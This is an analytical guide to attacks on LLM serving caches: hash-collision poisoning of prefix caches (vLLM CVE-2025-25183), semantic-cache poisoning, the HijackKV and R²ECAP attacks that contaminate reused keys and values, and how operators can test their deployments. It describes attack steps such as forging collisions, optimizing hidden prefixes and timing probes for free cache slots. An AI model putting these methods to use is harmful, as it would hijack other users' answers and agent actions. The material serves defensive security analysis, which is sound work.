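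The objection about access doesn't apply to bit flips from another account, because the attacker needs only ordinary privileges on the shared processor. But this attacker has very little control. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's tests, no single flip in the fraction or sign bit made more than 5.8% of the correct answers wrong. They rate the vulnerability at 5.3 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale, mainly because an exponent flip could make a service unusable. Without that possibility, the score would be 2.5. *GPUThor* cites attacks that used Rowhammer on graphics processors to take over the whole system. An attacker who got that far could edit replies directly and would have little need to tamper with the cache.

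Stored and transferred caches deserve the closest inspection because they are the only case in which an attacker could replace whole vectors without also having access to the reply. An operator who keeps caches on disk or sends them over a network should find out who can write to them, and recompute a sample of the entries before the server reuses them.

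## Checking whether cache lookups can return the wrong entry

An intact cache entry can still hijack an answer if the server uses it for the wrong request. Yamamoto and Matsuura describe this as a way to cause the same kind of damage as their bit flips through software alone. The attacker needs only an ordinary account on a service whose users share a cache. A checksum recorded when the server stored the entry would still match, so the operator has to check the lookup instead.

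### Why exact prefix caching is safe in principle

Zhang and colleagues argue in their work on HijackKV that when two prompts begin with the same tokens, the state that the server reuses depends only on the user's own input. In the first layer, the shared tokens have the same embeddings and positions in both prompts, and causal attention adds information only from the current and earlier tokens, which also match. The second layer therefore receives the same hidden states, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer.

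An attacker who sends the prefix first therefore gains nothing, because the server stores what it would have computed for the victim anyway. Apart from rounding, this holds as long as the server runs the same computation for both requests. If the server adds a steering vector only to one customer's requests, the stored state includes the vector's effect, and so affects any other customer who reuses that state.

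### How different prompts can get the same key

The argument assumes that the tokens are equal, but many servers only check whether the hashes are. vLLM computes the key of block j from the previous block's key and the block's own tokens:

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens of block j)

A block of tokens always produces the same key, but other blocks can produce that key too, which is called a collision. Many collisions must exist because a 64-bit key has only about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, while 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 can form more than 10⁸² different blocks. Cryptographic hash functions make it practically impossible to find a collision on purpose, but several serving programs use faster functions that lack this property.

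Suppose a toy server adds up the four token numbers in a block and uses the last two digits of the sum as the cache key. The victim's block contains tokens 12, 40, 7 and 31, so its cache key is 90. An attacker whose block starts with 25, 18 and 3 can reach the same cache key by adding token 44. If the attacker's request arrives first, the server stores the attention keys and values for the attacker's block under 90 and later uses them for the victim's block.

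The error can spread to later blocks, because each key depends on the one before. If the attacker's prompt continues with the same tokens as the victim's, the following blocks also get matching keys. The victim's request then reuses state that the model computed with the attacker's text in its context.

Recomputing the keys and values from the victim's tokens exposes collisions as well as tampering. The colliding block differs from the recomputed one in the first layer, but a later block with identical tokens differs only in higher layers.

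Software that compares the tokens themselves avoids returning the wrong entry. *Hashrope* (2026) describes a data structure for managing a model's context. It notes that an attacker can forge collisions when the hash parameters are public, and that comparing the content before reusing it rules out a wrong match.

### The vLLM flaw CVE-2025-25183

In February 2025, vLLM's developers published an advisory about such a flaw, CVE-2025-25183. vLLM computed its keys with Python's built-in hash function and started each chain from Python's empty value, None. Up to Python 3.11, the hash of None depended on a memory address that usually changed between runs, but Python 3.12 made the hash constant. Python also hashes token numbers the same way on every machine, so all affected servers running Python 3.12 computed the same keys for the same prompt. An attacker could search for a collision offline and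 use it against any of them.

According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), someone who knew the prompts in use could deliberately fill the cache with a colliding prompt, so that later requests would reuse state computed from different content. vLLM 0.7.2 fixed this by starting the hash chain from a value that changes on each run. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-25183* advises all users to upgrade and lists no known workaround.

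The advisory rates the flaw 2.6 out of 10 (low) on the CVSS scale. According to the advisory, the attack can be carried out over a network with an ordinary account, which raises the score. The score is still low because the advisory rates the attack as highly complex and dependent on some action by another user, with only a small effect on data integrity and none on confidentiality or availability.

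The advisory also estimates that a collision would occur once in a trillion requests, for a cache of 50,000 messages with an average prompt length of 300. This estimate assumes random hash values, so it applies to accidental collisions on a server with unpredictable keys, not to an attacker who can calculate the keys in advance.

Later work supports the rating only in part. Wu, Ying and colleagues found a collision in about 30 minutes on two processor cores, for roughly $0.05 (*Cache Me, Catch You*, NDSS security conference, 2026). Finding a collision is easy, but CVSS also counts an attack as complex when it depends on conditions the attacker does not control. The attacker has to know the victim's opening text token by token and get the colliding entry into the cache while the real one is absent. A frequently used system prompt rarely leaves the cache, but one that contains the date needs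 a new entry every day.

The low integrity rating is harder to defend. A collision with a shared system prompt can affect every user of an application until the server drops the entry. Changing only that rating from low to high would raise the CVSS score from 2.6 to 4.8. The higher score seems closer to the risk for an unpatched public service with a known system prompt, while 2.6 is reasonable for a private server with a few trusted users.

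On a patched server, the attacker has to find a collision by sending requests. *Cache Me, Catch You* estimates that this takes about a trillion messages and costs about $88 million on average. The estimate holds only while the starting value stays secret. Servers that share a cache need the same starting value, and the original problem returns if an operator sets it to a fixed, guessable number. kexinoh (2025), in *Submit #509958*, reported a similar flaw in AIBrix, another serving framework, and recommended a secret random value for the whole cluster.

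### Six attacks on serving frameworks

*Cache Me, Catch You* compares ten frameworks, seven of which have prefix caches. It lists five of these as vulnerable to collisions (vLLM, AIBrix, LMDeploy, rtp-llm and Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference) and the other two, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM, as unaffected. SGLang finds shared prefixes by matching token sequences in a tree. The remaining three, LangChain, GPTCache and ModelCache, offer semantic caches, which look for similar questions instead of identical tokens.

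The researchers tested six attacks on their own machines and report that all of them worked. They used GPTCache 0.1.44 and vLLM 0.6.4, which predates the fix.

| Attack | Cache | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a shared system prompt | Prefix cache | Every lookup hit the attacker's entry, and the planted instruction changed later answers |
| Collision with the full opening of another request | Prefix cache | A code checker no longer reported a malicious package that it had flagged before |
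| Collision between two blocks of one request | Prefix cache | The code checker overlooked the malicious block |
| Two different images with the same key | Image cache | A filter for dog pictures let one through |
| Planted questions that resemble real ones | Semantic cache | On average, 66% of test questions hit a poisoned entry |
| The same, with retrieved documents added to each question | Semantic cache | A similar hit rate with 100 planted questions instead of 500 |

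The system prompt attack is the clearest case of output hijacking with an unchanged prompt. The researchers ran the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the published system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and planted an instruction that replaced the name of a software package with a false one. The 100% figure is a cache hit rate. The study does not report the targeted success rate, which is how often the answers contained the false name.

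The attacker also has less precise control over the answer than one might expect from the hit rate. Wu and colleagues explain that after a collision the model reads the attacker's cached state but continues from the last token of the victim's prompt, so the answer differs from what either prompt would normally produce. An investigator who finds the attacker's request in the logs and runs it alone may therefore not get the answer the victim saw. To reproduce the hijack, the investigator has to send both requests in order to a test server with the same software version and starting value.

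The collision inside a single request is a borderline case because the malicious code is in the text of the request being answered. The model reuses the state of an earlier harmless block instead of processing that code, but a text filter could still detect it. In the other attacks on the code checker and the image filter, an attacker first submits something harmless and then the forbidden item with the same cache key. The victim is the operator who relies on the check.

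The image collision could be produced without a search. vLLM hashed the raw pixel data without the image's dimensions, so a 30 × 100 image and a 100 × 30 image with the same sequence of pixels got the same key. *PYSEC-2025-43* (2025), an entry in the open vulnerability database OSV, lists the flaw as affecting versions from 0.7.0 and fixed in 0.9.0. The study names the older version 0.6.4, so either the database's range or the study's description is probably incomplete. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-c65p-x677-fgj6* (2025) rates the flaw 4.2, or medium, for small effects on confidentiality and availability. It lists no effect on integrity, which fits poorly with a moderation system that approved a forbidden picture.

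The developers of vLLM, SGLang, GPTCache, AIBrix, rtp-llm and LMDeploy confirmed the reported problems. At the time of the study, vLLM, AIBrix and GPTCache had adopted fixes, including an optional filter in GPTCache that uses a language model to review cache hits. The study mentions no completed fix for rtp-llm or LMDeploy and does not list Text Generation Inference among the projects notified, so operators of these three should check the current code. Operators of vLLM should check both the version and how it chooses the starting value.

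### Semantic caches may not run the model at all

A semantic cache stores a question together with the finished answer. When a new question arrives, a separate embedding model turns the whole text into one vector e(q) and compares it with the stored vectors. The cache returns the old answer if the similarity reaches a threshold τ:

sim(e(q₁), e(q₂)) ≥ τ

A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. Suppose the question about Dallas has the vector (3, 4) and the threshold for a match is 0.8. A stored question with the vector (4, 3) has a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, so it matches. A stored question with the vector (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.6, so it does not match.

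To poison the cache, an attacker writes a question whose vector is close to that of a popular question, but whose wording makes the model give the answer the attacker wants. The service stores this answer and returns it to later users who ask the popular question, without running the language model for them. The attack hijacks the output without representation-level manipulation, because the model computed the answer normally from the attacker's text and nobody changed its hidden states or KV cache.

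A clean re-run gives the right answer whether the lookup returned the wrong saved answer or someone tampered with the KV cache, so it cannot distinguish the two. The operator should first check whether the model ran for the suspicious request. If it did not, the output came from a saved answer, and the log may still contain the earlier question that produced it.

### How often semantic poisoning works

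In *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, also presented at NDSS 2026, Wu, Wang and colleagues tested this on GPTCache and on the semantic caches of three cloud providers. They used three methods to obtain the false answer and made 500 attempts per method on each setup, with 1,000 other questions available to the cache.

| System | Attacker's knowledge of the cache | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
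| AWS Bedrock | None | 76–87% |
| Alibaba Higress | None | 77–93% |
| Azure | None | 85–91% |
| GPTCache | None | 78–94% |
| GPTCache | Embedding model and settings | 86–98% |

A language model judged whether the victim's answer had the meaning the attacker intended, so these figures are close to targeted success rates, although the answer did not have to match an exact wording. Reworded versions of the target question still received the false answer 95.7% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the cache, and 70.0% of the time when the attacker had tuned the planted question to the embedding model. The researchers suggest that tuning tied the planted question too closely to one wording.

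How long the false answer lasts depends on the service. Alibaba's cache deletes entries after ten seconds by default, and the tests used the same limit for AWS and Azure. An attacker on such a service has to plant the answer repeatedly. GPTCache keeps up to 1,000 entries by default and removes the oldest when it is full.

The two NDSS studies found different effects from a stricter threshold. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, the poisoned hit rate fell sharply above 0.75, while in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* the attack's success was stable up to 0.95. The difference probably comes from the test questions. The first study planted general variations on a customer request and tested them with other customers' wording, while the second built each planted question for one target and tested it with that target. A higher threshold may therefore protect against broad poisoning but do little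 against an attack on a specific question.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, explain the problem as a conflict between two purposes of a key. A secure hash should change completely when the input changes slightly, but a semantic cache needs similar questions to get similar keys. They also derive a lower limit on the share of wrong hits:

share of wrong hits ≥ 1 − P(the saved answer is right) / P(the cache returns it)

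If an entry matches 10% of incoming questions but its answer is right for only 4% of incoming questions, at least 60% of its hits are wrong, because at most 4 of every 10 hits can be correct. This lower bound falls to zero when the answer is right for at least as many questions as the entry matches. The bound applies to ordinary errors on a given mix of questions, so it does not prove that every semantic cache is open to attack.

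*From Similarity to Vulnerability* took 50 ordinary questions and, without access to the target's embedding model, searched for endings that could be added to unrelated malicious prompts to bring them close to those questions. On GPTCache, the best version reached a hit rate of 86.9%, and 81.1% of the questions received an answer that showed the injected behavior. Hit rates were 80.6% on AWS Bedrock and 88.3% on Azure. When the attacker prepared the prompts on a different embedding model from the cache's, hit rates ranged from 50% to 87%.

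The same study tested agents that reuse saved tool calls. The attack reduced the share of correct tool choices from 93.2% to 8.7%. The paper's formula defines the 8.7% as the share of choices that matched the attacker's target, but its discussion describes it as the remaining accuracy, and that reading also fits the reported hit rate of 90.6%. In a case study, a planted entry made a financial agent place an order to sell shares when its user had only asked about market news, so a hijacked answer can lead to an action before anyone reads it.

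One part of this study does involve the model's state: a semantic KV cache, which stores keys and values instead of answers and looks them up by similarity. The model still runs, but on keys and values computed from another text, so poisoning the cache is representation-level manipulation, as in some attacks on position-independent reuse. The best hit rate was 85.8%, almost the same as for saved answers.

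In *LaCache*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated versions of both attacks on two other language models. They report hit rates of 79% to 95% in their main test, but count only planted questions that had first produced the intended false answer. Multiplying the hit rate by the share of planted questions that produced that answer gives overall success of 61% to 76%, which is lower than most of the original figures but still high enough for the threat to be real.

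The vectors alone cannot always reveal a wrong match, because an embedding can lose the information that separates a valid match from an invalid one (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026, *Similarity Is Not Validity*). An operator therefore has to examine the stored question's text or generate a fresh answer to compare with the saved one. Liang and colleagues compared the first 20 tokens of the two answers, which reduced the hit rates in their main test to 4% or less. But the attack still succeeded in 17% of attempts when the planted answer began correctly and added the harmful part later, so an operator who samples saved answers by hand should read them to the end.

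## Checking whether shared caches carry an earlier user's text

With position-independent reuse, a server reuses a passage's cache whatever text came before it, so the cached state can carry the influence of another user's text. Comparing tokens before reuse guards against hash collisions but doesn't catch this problem, because the passage's tokens match. The attacker doesn't need access to the server's memory or a bug in the lookup.

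### Why servers reuse passages in new places

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and puts several of them into the prompt. One employee's prompt might contain the staff list followed by the holiday policy, and another's might contain the travel rules followed by the same policy. Because different text comes before the policy in each prompt, a server with only prefix caching has to process the policy twice.

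This repetition is slow. *CacheBlend* (Yao, Ray and colleagues, 2024) reports that prefilling a 4,000-token prompt on a single graphics processor takes about three seconds for a 34-billion-parameter Llama model and six seconds for a 70-billion-parameter one. The paper's system reuses passages wherever they appear, and it produced the first token 2.2 to 3.3 times sooner than a full computation.

When software moves a stored passage, it has to correct the passage's position. Many models mark position by rotating each key, so the software can rotate a stored key further to match the new position. The value vectors need no such change. But the rotation corrects only the position, and the stored keys and values still reflect the old context.

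Reusing text that was cached without the context before it can ruin an answer even when there is no attacker. Yao and colleagues asked a model how many more World Cup goals Messi had scored than Ronaldo, and gave it one passage about each player. When they encoded the passages separately and joined the two caches, the model rambled and failed to answer, because the tokens of the second passage had never attended to the first.

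### What a passage keeps from the text before it

Identical text can have different hidden states depending on what comes before it. For example, suppose a passage token enters the first layer with the hidden state (2, 0) and has the value vector (1, 0). If nothing comes before it, it attends only to itself, and the attention step gives (2, 0) + (1, 0) = (3, 0). If an instruction with the value vector (0, 4) comes first and receives a quarter of the attention, the result is (2, 0) + 0.75 × (1, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 4) = (2.75, 1).

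The second layer computes each passage token's key and value from the first layer's output, which already includes information from the earlier instruction. Deleting the instruction's own cache entries afterwards does not remove that information from the passage's entries. The passage's first-layer entries are the same with or without the instruction, apart from position, so an inspector who recomputes only that layer will find nothing wrong.

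*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) shows how such leftovers can determine an answer. Li gave models a rule, for example that a customer may cancel an order only while its status is pending, and the status of one order. Li then changed the status by overwriting only the cached keys and values of the status tokens. The models still answered according to the old status, because during prefill they had already computed the conclusion and stored it in the vectors of later tokens, especially punctuation and line breaks. Overwriting the status recovered almost none of the correct decision in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and about 14% in Mistral-7B.

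In another test, Li replaced the vectors of these later tokens with ones from a prompt that led to the opposite conclusion. The models then reached that opposite conclusion, although the cached status itself still supported the original decision. Li was studying how to edit caches with little computation, not how to attack them, but the result suggests why an attacker's text can still affect the output after the server has dropped it.

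The effect depended on how the model answered. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning first, overwriting only the status was enough for it to decide correctly.

### How selective recomputation chooses tokens

Selective recomputation repairs part of the mismatch by recomputing some of the reused entries in the new context. CacheBlend runs every token through the first layer, finds those whose state differs most from the stored version, and narrows this selection at each later layer. It uses the cached entries for the other tokens. Yao and colleagues found that recomputing 10% to 20% of tokens kept answer quality close to that of full recomputation, since most tokens attend little to other passages.

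*EPIC* (2024) describes a simpler method that recomputes the first few tokens of every passage except the first. When a model encodes a passage alone, the passage's opening tokens attract a large share of the attention because they come first. After the software joins several passages, the opening tokens of each one draw attention away from the relevant text. *RelaxKV* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the user's question to choose which tokens to recompute and which earlier text to include in the computation.

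These methods aim to restore accuracy, not to remove hostile influence. *CacheWeave* (2026) found that selective recomputation did not consistently match the accuracy of full computation across the models and tasks it tested. A recomputed token can also pick up new contamination because it attends to stored entries earlier in the prompt.

### HijackKV from the victim's side

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The assistant adds a page from a shared geography handbook to the prompt, and the page correctly lists Austin as the capital of Texas. The server finds the page in its cache and reuses the stored keys and values, but the assistant answers "Sacramento".

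Earlier that day, another user had sent a request containing the same page with a prepared text in front of it. The model processed the two together, so the text affected the page's state. The server stored that state under the page's own tokens. The employee's request matched those tokens but did not contain the prepared text, so a log of the employee's complete prompt, including the handbook page, would look normal.

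Zhang and colleagues call this attack HijackKV. The attacker prepares the text by trying out both requests on a local model. The model processes the text followed by the page, the server drops the text, and the victim then asks a question about the page. An automatic search revises the text to make the chosen false answer to that question as probable as possible, keeping the changes that raise its probability. The published example is a string of unrelated word fragments and symbols.

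The attacker has to guess which page the victim will use and roughly what the victim will ask, but the exact wording of the question matters little. When Zhang and colleagues rephrased each question in five ways, the model still gave the attacker's chosen answer in 94% of cases.

### How often HijackKV worked

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on their own machines with four question-answering datasets: HotpotQA, SQuAD, MedQA and PubMedQA. They took 200 questions from each, all with contexts that contained the answer, and had a language model write a plausible false answer to each question as the target. The three main models were Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen3-8B. The simulated server reused 30% of the context from the cache and, where it used selective recomputation, recomputed 10% of the reused tokens. The attacker had an identical copy of the model.

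The table averages the results over the twelve combinations of model and question set.

| Reuse method | Correct answers without an attack | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reuse | 79% | – | – |
| Reuse without recomputation | 62% | 98% | 96% |
| Recomputing randomly chosen tokens | 69% | 93% | 90% |
| Recomputing EPIC's choice of tokens | 74% | 93% | 87% |
| Recomputing CacheBlend's choice of tokens | 75% | 93% | 88% |

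Recomputing 10% of the reused tokens restored most of the lost accuracy but did little to weaken the attack. Good answers to ordinary questions therefore don't show that recomputation has removed the attack from the cache. The headline success rate of 94% matches the average for untargeted attacks across the four methods, while the average for targeted attacks is 90%.

Yes-or-no questions, where any changed answer may hit the target, cannot explain most of the targeted successes. On HotpotQA and SQuAD, whose answers are mostly open-ended, the average targeted success rate when CacheBlend chose the tokens to recompute was almost the same as over all four datasets. In a separate test on HotpotQA, a random text in front of the passage never produced the target, while the optimized text always did when the server recomputed nothing. The disturbance that any cache reuse causes is therefore not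 enough to explain the attack.

The untargeted rates are harder to interpret. Reuse alone changes some answers, as shown by the fall in accuracy from 79% to 62%. Zhang and colleagues compare each attacked answer with the one from "the benign setting", but do not make clear whether that setting includes reuse. If it does not, the untargeted rates include some changes the attacker did not cause.

The rows for EPIC and CacheBlend name only the rules the server used to choose which tokens to recompute. Zhang and colleagues applied both rules to passages that the model had encoded after the attacker's text. The EPIC system itself encodes each passage with nothing before it, so the 87% does not measure success against that system.

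The test prompts told the models to answer strictly from the context, in one to three words or by choosing an option, without explanation. Li's result suggests that a model that reasons in writing might return to the uncontaminated part of the context and correct itself. Zhang and colleagues did not compare answers given with and without written reasoning.

The researchers did test one task with longer outputs. They contaminated the cached state of a coding assistant's shared instruction files so that the model began its program with nonsense. On the HumanEval programming tasks, this worked 98% of the time when tokens were sampled with little randomness and 92% of the time with much more. Random sampling therefore offers little protection, but spoiling a program is much easier than making a model write a particular harmful one.

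At least one item in the published material also looks faulty. Its question is which of two people was born first, but the listed correct answer is "Fujioka", a place in Japan. One bad item would hardly affect the averages, but it is a reason to check the questions before relying on exact percentages.

### How much of the context stays affected

If a share r of the context comes from the attacker's request and the server recomputes a share c of those tokens, the share that keeps its old state is

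affected share = r × (1 − c)

In the main tests r was 30% and c was 10%, so 0.30 × 0.90 = 27% of the context stayed affected. In a context of 2,000 tokens, the server would reuse 600, recompute 60 of those and leave 540 unchanged. The 27% counts only the tokens that keep the stored state, and leaves out any influence that spreads from them to the recomputed tokens and the question.

Zhang and colleagues varied r on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B:

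| Context reused | Affected after 10% recomputation | Targeted success, no recomputation | Targeted success, EPIC's choice | Targeted success, CacheBlend's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 81% | 53% | 71% |
| 20% | 18% | 93% | 78% | 78% |
| 30% | 27% | 100% | 85% | 89% |
| 40% | 36% | 100% | 91% | 93% |
| 50% | 45% | 100% | 96% | 99% |

(For the smallest share, their text gives an affected share of 7%, but the settings listed with the results give 9%.)

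The attack's success rate falls much more slowly than the affected share of the prompt. Cutting that share by two thirds, from 27% to 9%, lowers the success rate with CacheBlend's choice only from 89% to 71%. This may be partly because an attacker can choose the passage that contains the answer, which can matter more than all the rest of the prompt. A low cache hit rate is therefore weak evidence that an operator's system is safe.

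The size of the stored passages made little difference. When the smallest unit the server would reuse grew from 32 to 512 tokens, the targeted rate stayed between 84% and 91% with either system's choice of tokens.

### Unrelated text and other models

The influence weakens when other text comes between the contaminated passage and the question. With no text in between, the average targeted rate over the four reuse methods was 92%. It fell to 55% after 1,024 unrelated tokens and 47% after 2,048. Zhang and colleagues present this as persistence over a conversation, but they tested it with filler text rather than real exchanges, in which the user might return to the subject or question the answer.

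To test an attacker without a copy of the target, they prepared the texts on Llama-3.1-8B and used them against other models. These figures are again averages over the four reuse methods, on HotpotQA:

| Target model | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 92% | 16% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90% | 44% |
| Qwen3-4B | 88% | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen3-14B | 65% | 39% |
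| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 37% |

An attacker without a copy of the target model can often make the answer wrong but has much less control over its content. The 37% on Llama-3.3-70B is still high enough to matter if the attacker can try repeatedly. An attacker might do better by preparing the attack on Llama-3.3-70B itself, which Zhang and colleagues did not do, although its weights are public.

They attribute the low targeted rates on small models to a gap in ability, since less capable models may represent text differently. This does not explain the result for Llama-3.2-3B. Without an attack, it answered slightly fewer questions correctly than Qwen3-4B, but under attack it gave the attacker's answer four times as often. Llama-3.2-3B belongs to the same family as the model used to prepare the texts, so model family probably matters as well.

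### Reused reasoning and R²ECAP

Some systems also save the state of a model's own earlier answers, because reusing it can improve answers to related questions. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, published in October 2026, describes R²ECAP, an attack on this practice. The targeted system drops the preliminary reasoning but keeps the final response and the state the model computed for it. When a new question resembles a stored response, the system puts that response's state in front of the question.

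The attacker uses ordinary chat messages to lead the model first to reason towards a wrong result, under an altered version of the task, and then to write a response containing that result. If the attacker saves the response to a store that all users share, the system can later retrieve it for someone else. The attacker needs access only to the model's text, not to its weights or probabilities.

The researchers tested Gemma-2-9B, GLM-4-9B and Qwen2.5-7B on one set of science questions and two sets of programming tasks. They counted a programming attempt as a success only if the code ran and showed the chosen wrong behavior, such as sorting in descending instead of ascending order. The ranges cover the three models.

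| Task | Victim asks the same question | System retrieves the state for a different question |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 46–79% | 20–24% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 40–71% | 37–46% |
| More complex programs (BigCodeBench) | 61–77% | 16–28% |

In the same-question tests, R²ECAP also did better than the researchers' re-run of HijackKV in eight of nine combinations of model and task.

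The retrieval result for science questions is weak evidence. GPQA questions have four options, so a model guessing at random would choose the target 25% of the time, slightly more often than models did under the attack. The researchers acknowledge that models sometimes chose the target without any poisoned state. Models are much less likely to match the target by chance when writing programs, so those results are more informative. The attack probably carried over better between programming tasks because related tasks shared the same wrong behavior, while the science questions in a group shared only a word.

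The rates also apply only when the attacker has already filled the store. The researchers built it directly from prepared pairs of reasoning and response, and by their description it held only the attacker's entries. In a real system, legitimate entries would compete for retrieval. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to obtain suitable pairs through conversation alone, and succeeded in 94% of trials with two rounds of responses but only 27% with three. They did not measure planting, retrieval and hijacking together.

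### What the discarded reasoning adds

To isolate the effect of the discarded reasoning, the researchers computed the state of the same retained response twice, once after the reasoning and once alone. They placed both versions at the same position in the new prompt. Every model produced the target more often with the version computed after the reasoning, on every task, and the differences were largest on the programming tasks. Since the visible text was identical, the difference must come from the discarded reasoning.

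But the retained text also contains the target. For a programming task, it includes the complete wrong program, which could mislead the model even if the system computed the retained text's state without the text that preceded it. Only the difference in success rate between the two versions measures hidden influence, so the full success rate overstates it.

The attack appears to need the retained text. When the researchers supplied only misleading reasoning and did not control the response, the attack's success rate on the programming tasks was between 0% and 12%. An operator who read the stored responses could therefore find wrong programs, although a text classifier flagged only 1% of the responses.

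In a further experiment, the researchers kept the target out of the retained text. They wrote pairs of reasoning texts that differed only in the answer they named, and followed each with the same passage, which named neither answer. They used the difference between the two resulting states to shift the state of the passage in Qwen2.5-7B. In 83 of 96 cases, this moved the model's preference towards the answer named in the corresponding discarded text.

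The typical effect was modest, with the odds between the two answers differing by a factor of about 1.4 between versions at the median. The experiment measured the answers' probabilities, not how often the model's answer changed. It is good evidence that specific information can survive in the state alone, but it does not show that a hijack would work reliably without the retained text.

### Conditions an attacker needs

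HijackKV requires a server that reuses cached passages regardless of position and shares them between users. The server must also store the state it computed for a passage during a user's request, when that user's earlier text came before the passage. If the server encodes each passage alone before storing it, the attacker's text never enters the stored state.

The attacker also needs the passage to be absent from the cache, because the server would reuse an existing clean copy for the attacker's request. Popular passages are likely to be cached already and rare ones are seldom reused, so Zhang and colleagues think the best targets are moderately shared texts, such as internal documents, code files or instruction files for agents.

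An attacker can look for a free slot by timing responses. In preliminary tests, Zhang and colleagues used one query to judge whether a passage was in the cache and were right 81% of the time. But the query may store a clean copy of the passage or keep an existing copy from expiring, so checking too often can spoil the attack.

Finally, a victim has to reuse the entry before the server removes it. A server that deletes its oldest entries first regularly frees slots, while one that keeps recently or frequently used entries protects popular passages for longer.

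The success rates for HijackKV apply only once the attacker has met these conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the slot is free in 20% of attempts and a victim reuses the entry in time in half of those. With a targeted success rate of 88%, the chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.88, or about 9%. Nobody has measured the first two numbers on a real service, and Zhang and colleagues say that a full assessment would need records of real traffic.

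An operator can check the most important points by reading the configuration and code. If the server reuses only exact prefixes, or never shares entries between customers, one customer cannot use HijackKV against another. If it reuses other passages across customers, the operator should check whether the stored state comes from live requests.

An operator can check directly by encoding a sample of stored passages, each on its own, and comparing the results with the cache in every layer after correcting the keys for position. If the server is supposed to encode passages alone, any difference larger than rounding error means something else affected the state. Differences are normal on a server that stores state from live requests, so the operator also needs the request that created the entry, and can find it only if the server recorded which request that was.

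### Whether this is prompt injection by a longer route

The attacker in HijackKV first sends hostile text to a model, and the model's processing of that text causes the later harm. On this view, the cache only delays an ordinary prompt injection. A service that inspected every request before sharing the resulting cache might stop the attack.

HijackKV begins like a prompt injection, but a prompt injection leaves its hostile text in the victim's input. In HijackKV, that text is in neither the question nor any document, so filtering the victim's prompt would not stop the attack.

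An instruction that works well as a prompt injection may work poorly here. Zhang and colleagues put a plain instruction to give the false answer in front of the passage, then removed it as in the main attack. The model gave the false answer in 17.5% of cases. The rate was 23.5% with a longer piece of plain misinformation and 100% with the optimized text. Plain text can therefore still affect the answer through the passage's state, but the reliable attack depends on text chosen for its effect on that state.

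R²ECAP is closer to prompt injection because the retained response contains the wrong result in readable text. If the stored response counts as part of the victim's input, it will appear in a complete log. The discarded reasoning strengthens the effect through the cached state, so the attack combines poisoned text with manipulation of the model's internal representations.

### Whether this is an ordinary cache-design fault

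A cache is unsafe when its key leaves out something that affects the stored value. In HijackKV, the key covers the passage's tokens, but the stored vectors also depend on the text before the passage. An engineer could reasonably call this a caching mistake that isn't specific to language models.

Published designs support this view. *DARIC* (2026) describes position-independent reuse as generating a cache for each document independently, and CacheWeave describes it similarly. In EPIC, users submit a passage in advance and receive an identifier for later requests. The model encodes the passage with no preceding text, so the stored state depends only on the passage. Zhang and colleagues accept that their attack applies less to systems that encode passages independently.

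In CacheBlend, Yao and colleagues generally assume that the software has encoded each passage alone in advance. But when a passage is missing from the store, their implementation saves the state that the model computes while answering a request, and later finds it by a hash of the passage's text. As they describe it, this state can reflect whatever text came before the passage. The attack works only on caches that store this kind of state, not on every system that reuses passages.

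The server has two obvious fixes. It can include all the preceding text in the cache key, which turns the system back into prefix caching and gives up most of the reuse, or it can encode each new passage alone, which requires an extra computation and may reduce accuracy. Studies disagree on how much accuracy is lost. Li reused separately encoded instructions in twelve models and found the outputs very close to those of a full computation, while CacheWeave reports that independent encoding often falls short even after training or selective recomputation.

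The objection explains the cause of HijackKV well, but it makes the fault sound easier to spot than it is. The tokens match, and some difference in state is normal wherever the server reuses cached state across contexts, so the operator cannot treat every difference as an attack without giving up that reuse.

The objection applies less well to R²ECAP. Systems that reuse reasoning are designed to keep the influence of earlier thinking because it can improve later answers. Encoding only the retained response would remove the hidden part of the attack, but it would also remove any useful information the system was designed to preserve from the discarded reasoning.

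## Testing a deployment and reading the results

An operator who knows that users share cached state can run a test to measure how often that state would change an answer. The tester should settle the assumptions, questions and scoring rules before running it, because choosing them after seeing the results can bias the outcome.

### Preparing the test

The tester first decides what the attacker can see and change. For a shared cache, the attacker might have an ordinary account and, if the model's weights are public, an identical local copy of the model. For a cache stored on disk, the attacker might have write access to the storage. The tester should state this assumption with every success rate.

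Next, the tester decides which questions to ask and which false answers will count as hits. Zhang and colleagues chose false answers of the same type as the correct ones, replacing a date with a nearby date or a person with another person. Such targets are realistic, but a confused model might also produce them by accident. An invented place name is better evidence of control because the model would almost never give it otherwise. It also does little harm if a test answer leaks. If the tester tunes anything, such as the planted text, the final measurement should use new questions. Yamamoto and Matsuura did something similar in their study of flipped bits. Their first round suggested that harm falls on questions the model sometimes gets wrong, so they wrote this down as a hypothesis and tested it on new questions.

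The tester should use an isolated copy of the deployment, with the same software versions and cache settings but no real users, because a planted entry in the live system could reach a customer. The tester should also clear the cache between trials so that one trial cannot affect the next. Each trial's log should record whether the server reused the planted entry, since the entry's effect can't be measured if it was never reused.

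Clearing only part of the cache can distort the result. If the tester asks the victim's question to get a baseline, plants the altered state, and asks again, the server may reuse the state it cached for the question before the attack, reducing the attack's effect. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's trivia test, a flip changed 0.26% of correct answers when the server had already cached the rest of the prompt, and 0.53% when it had not.

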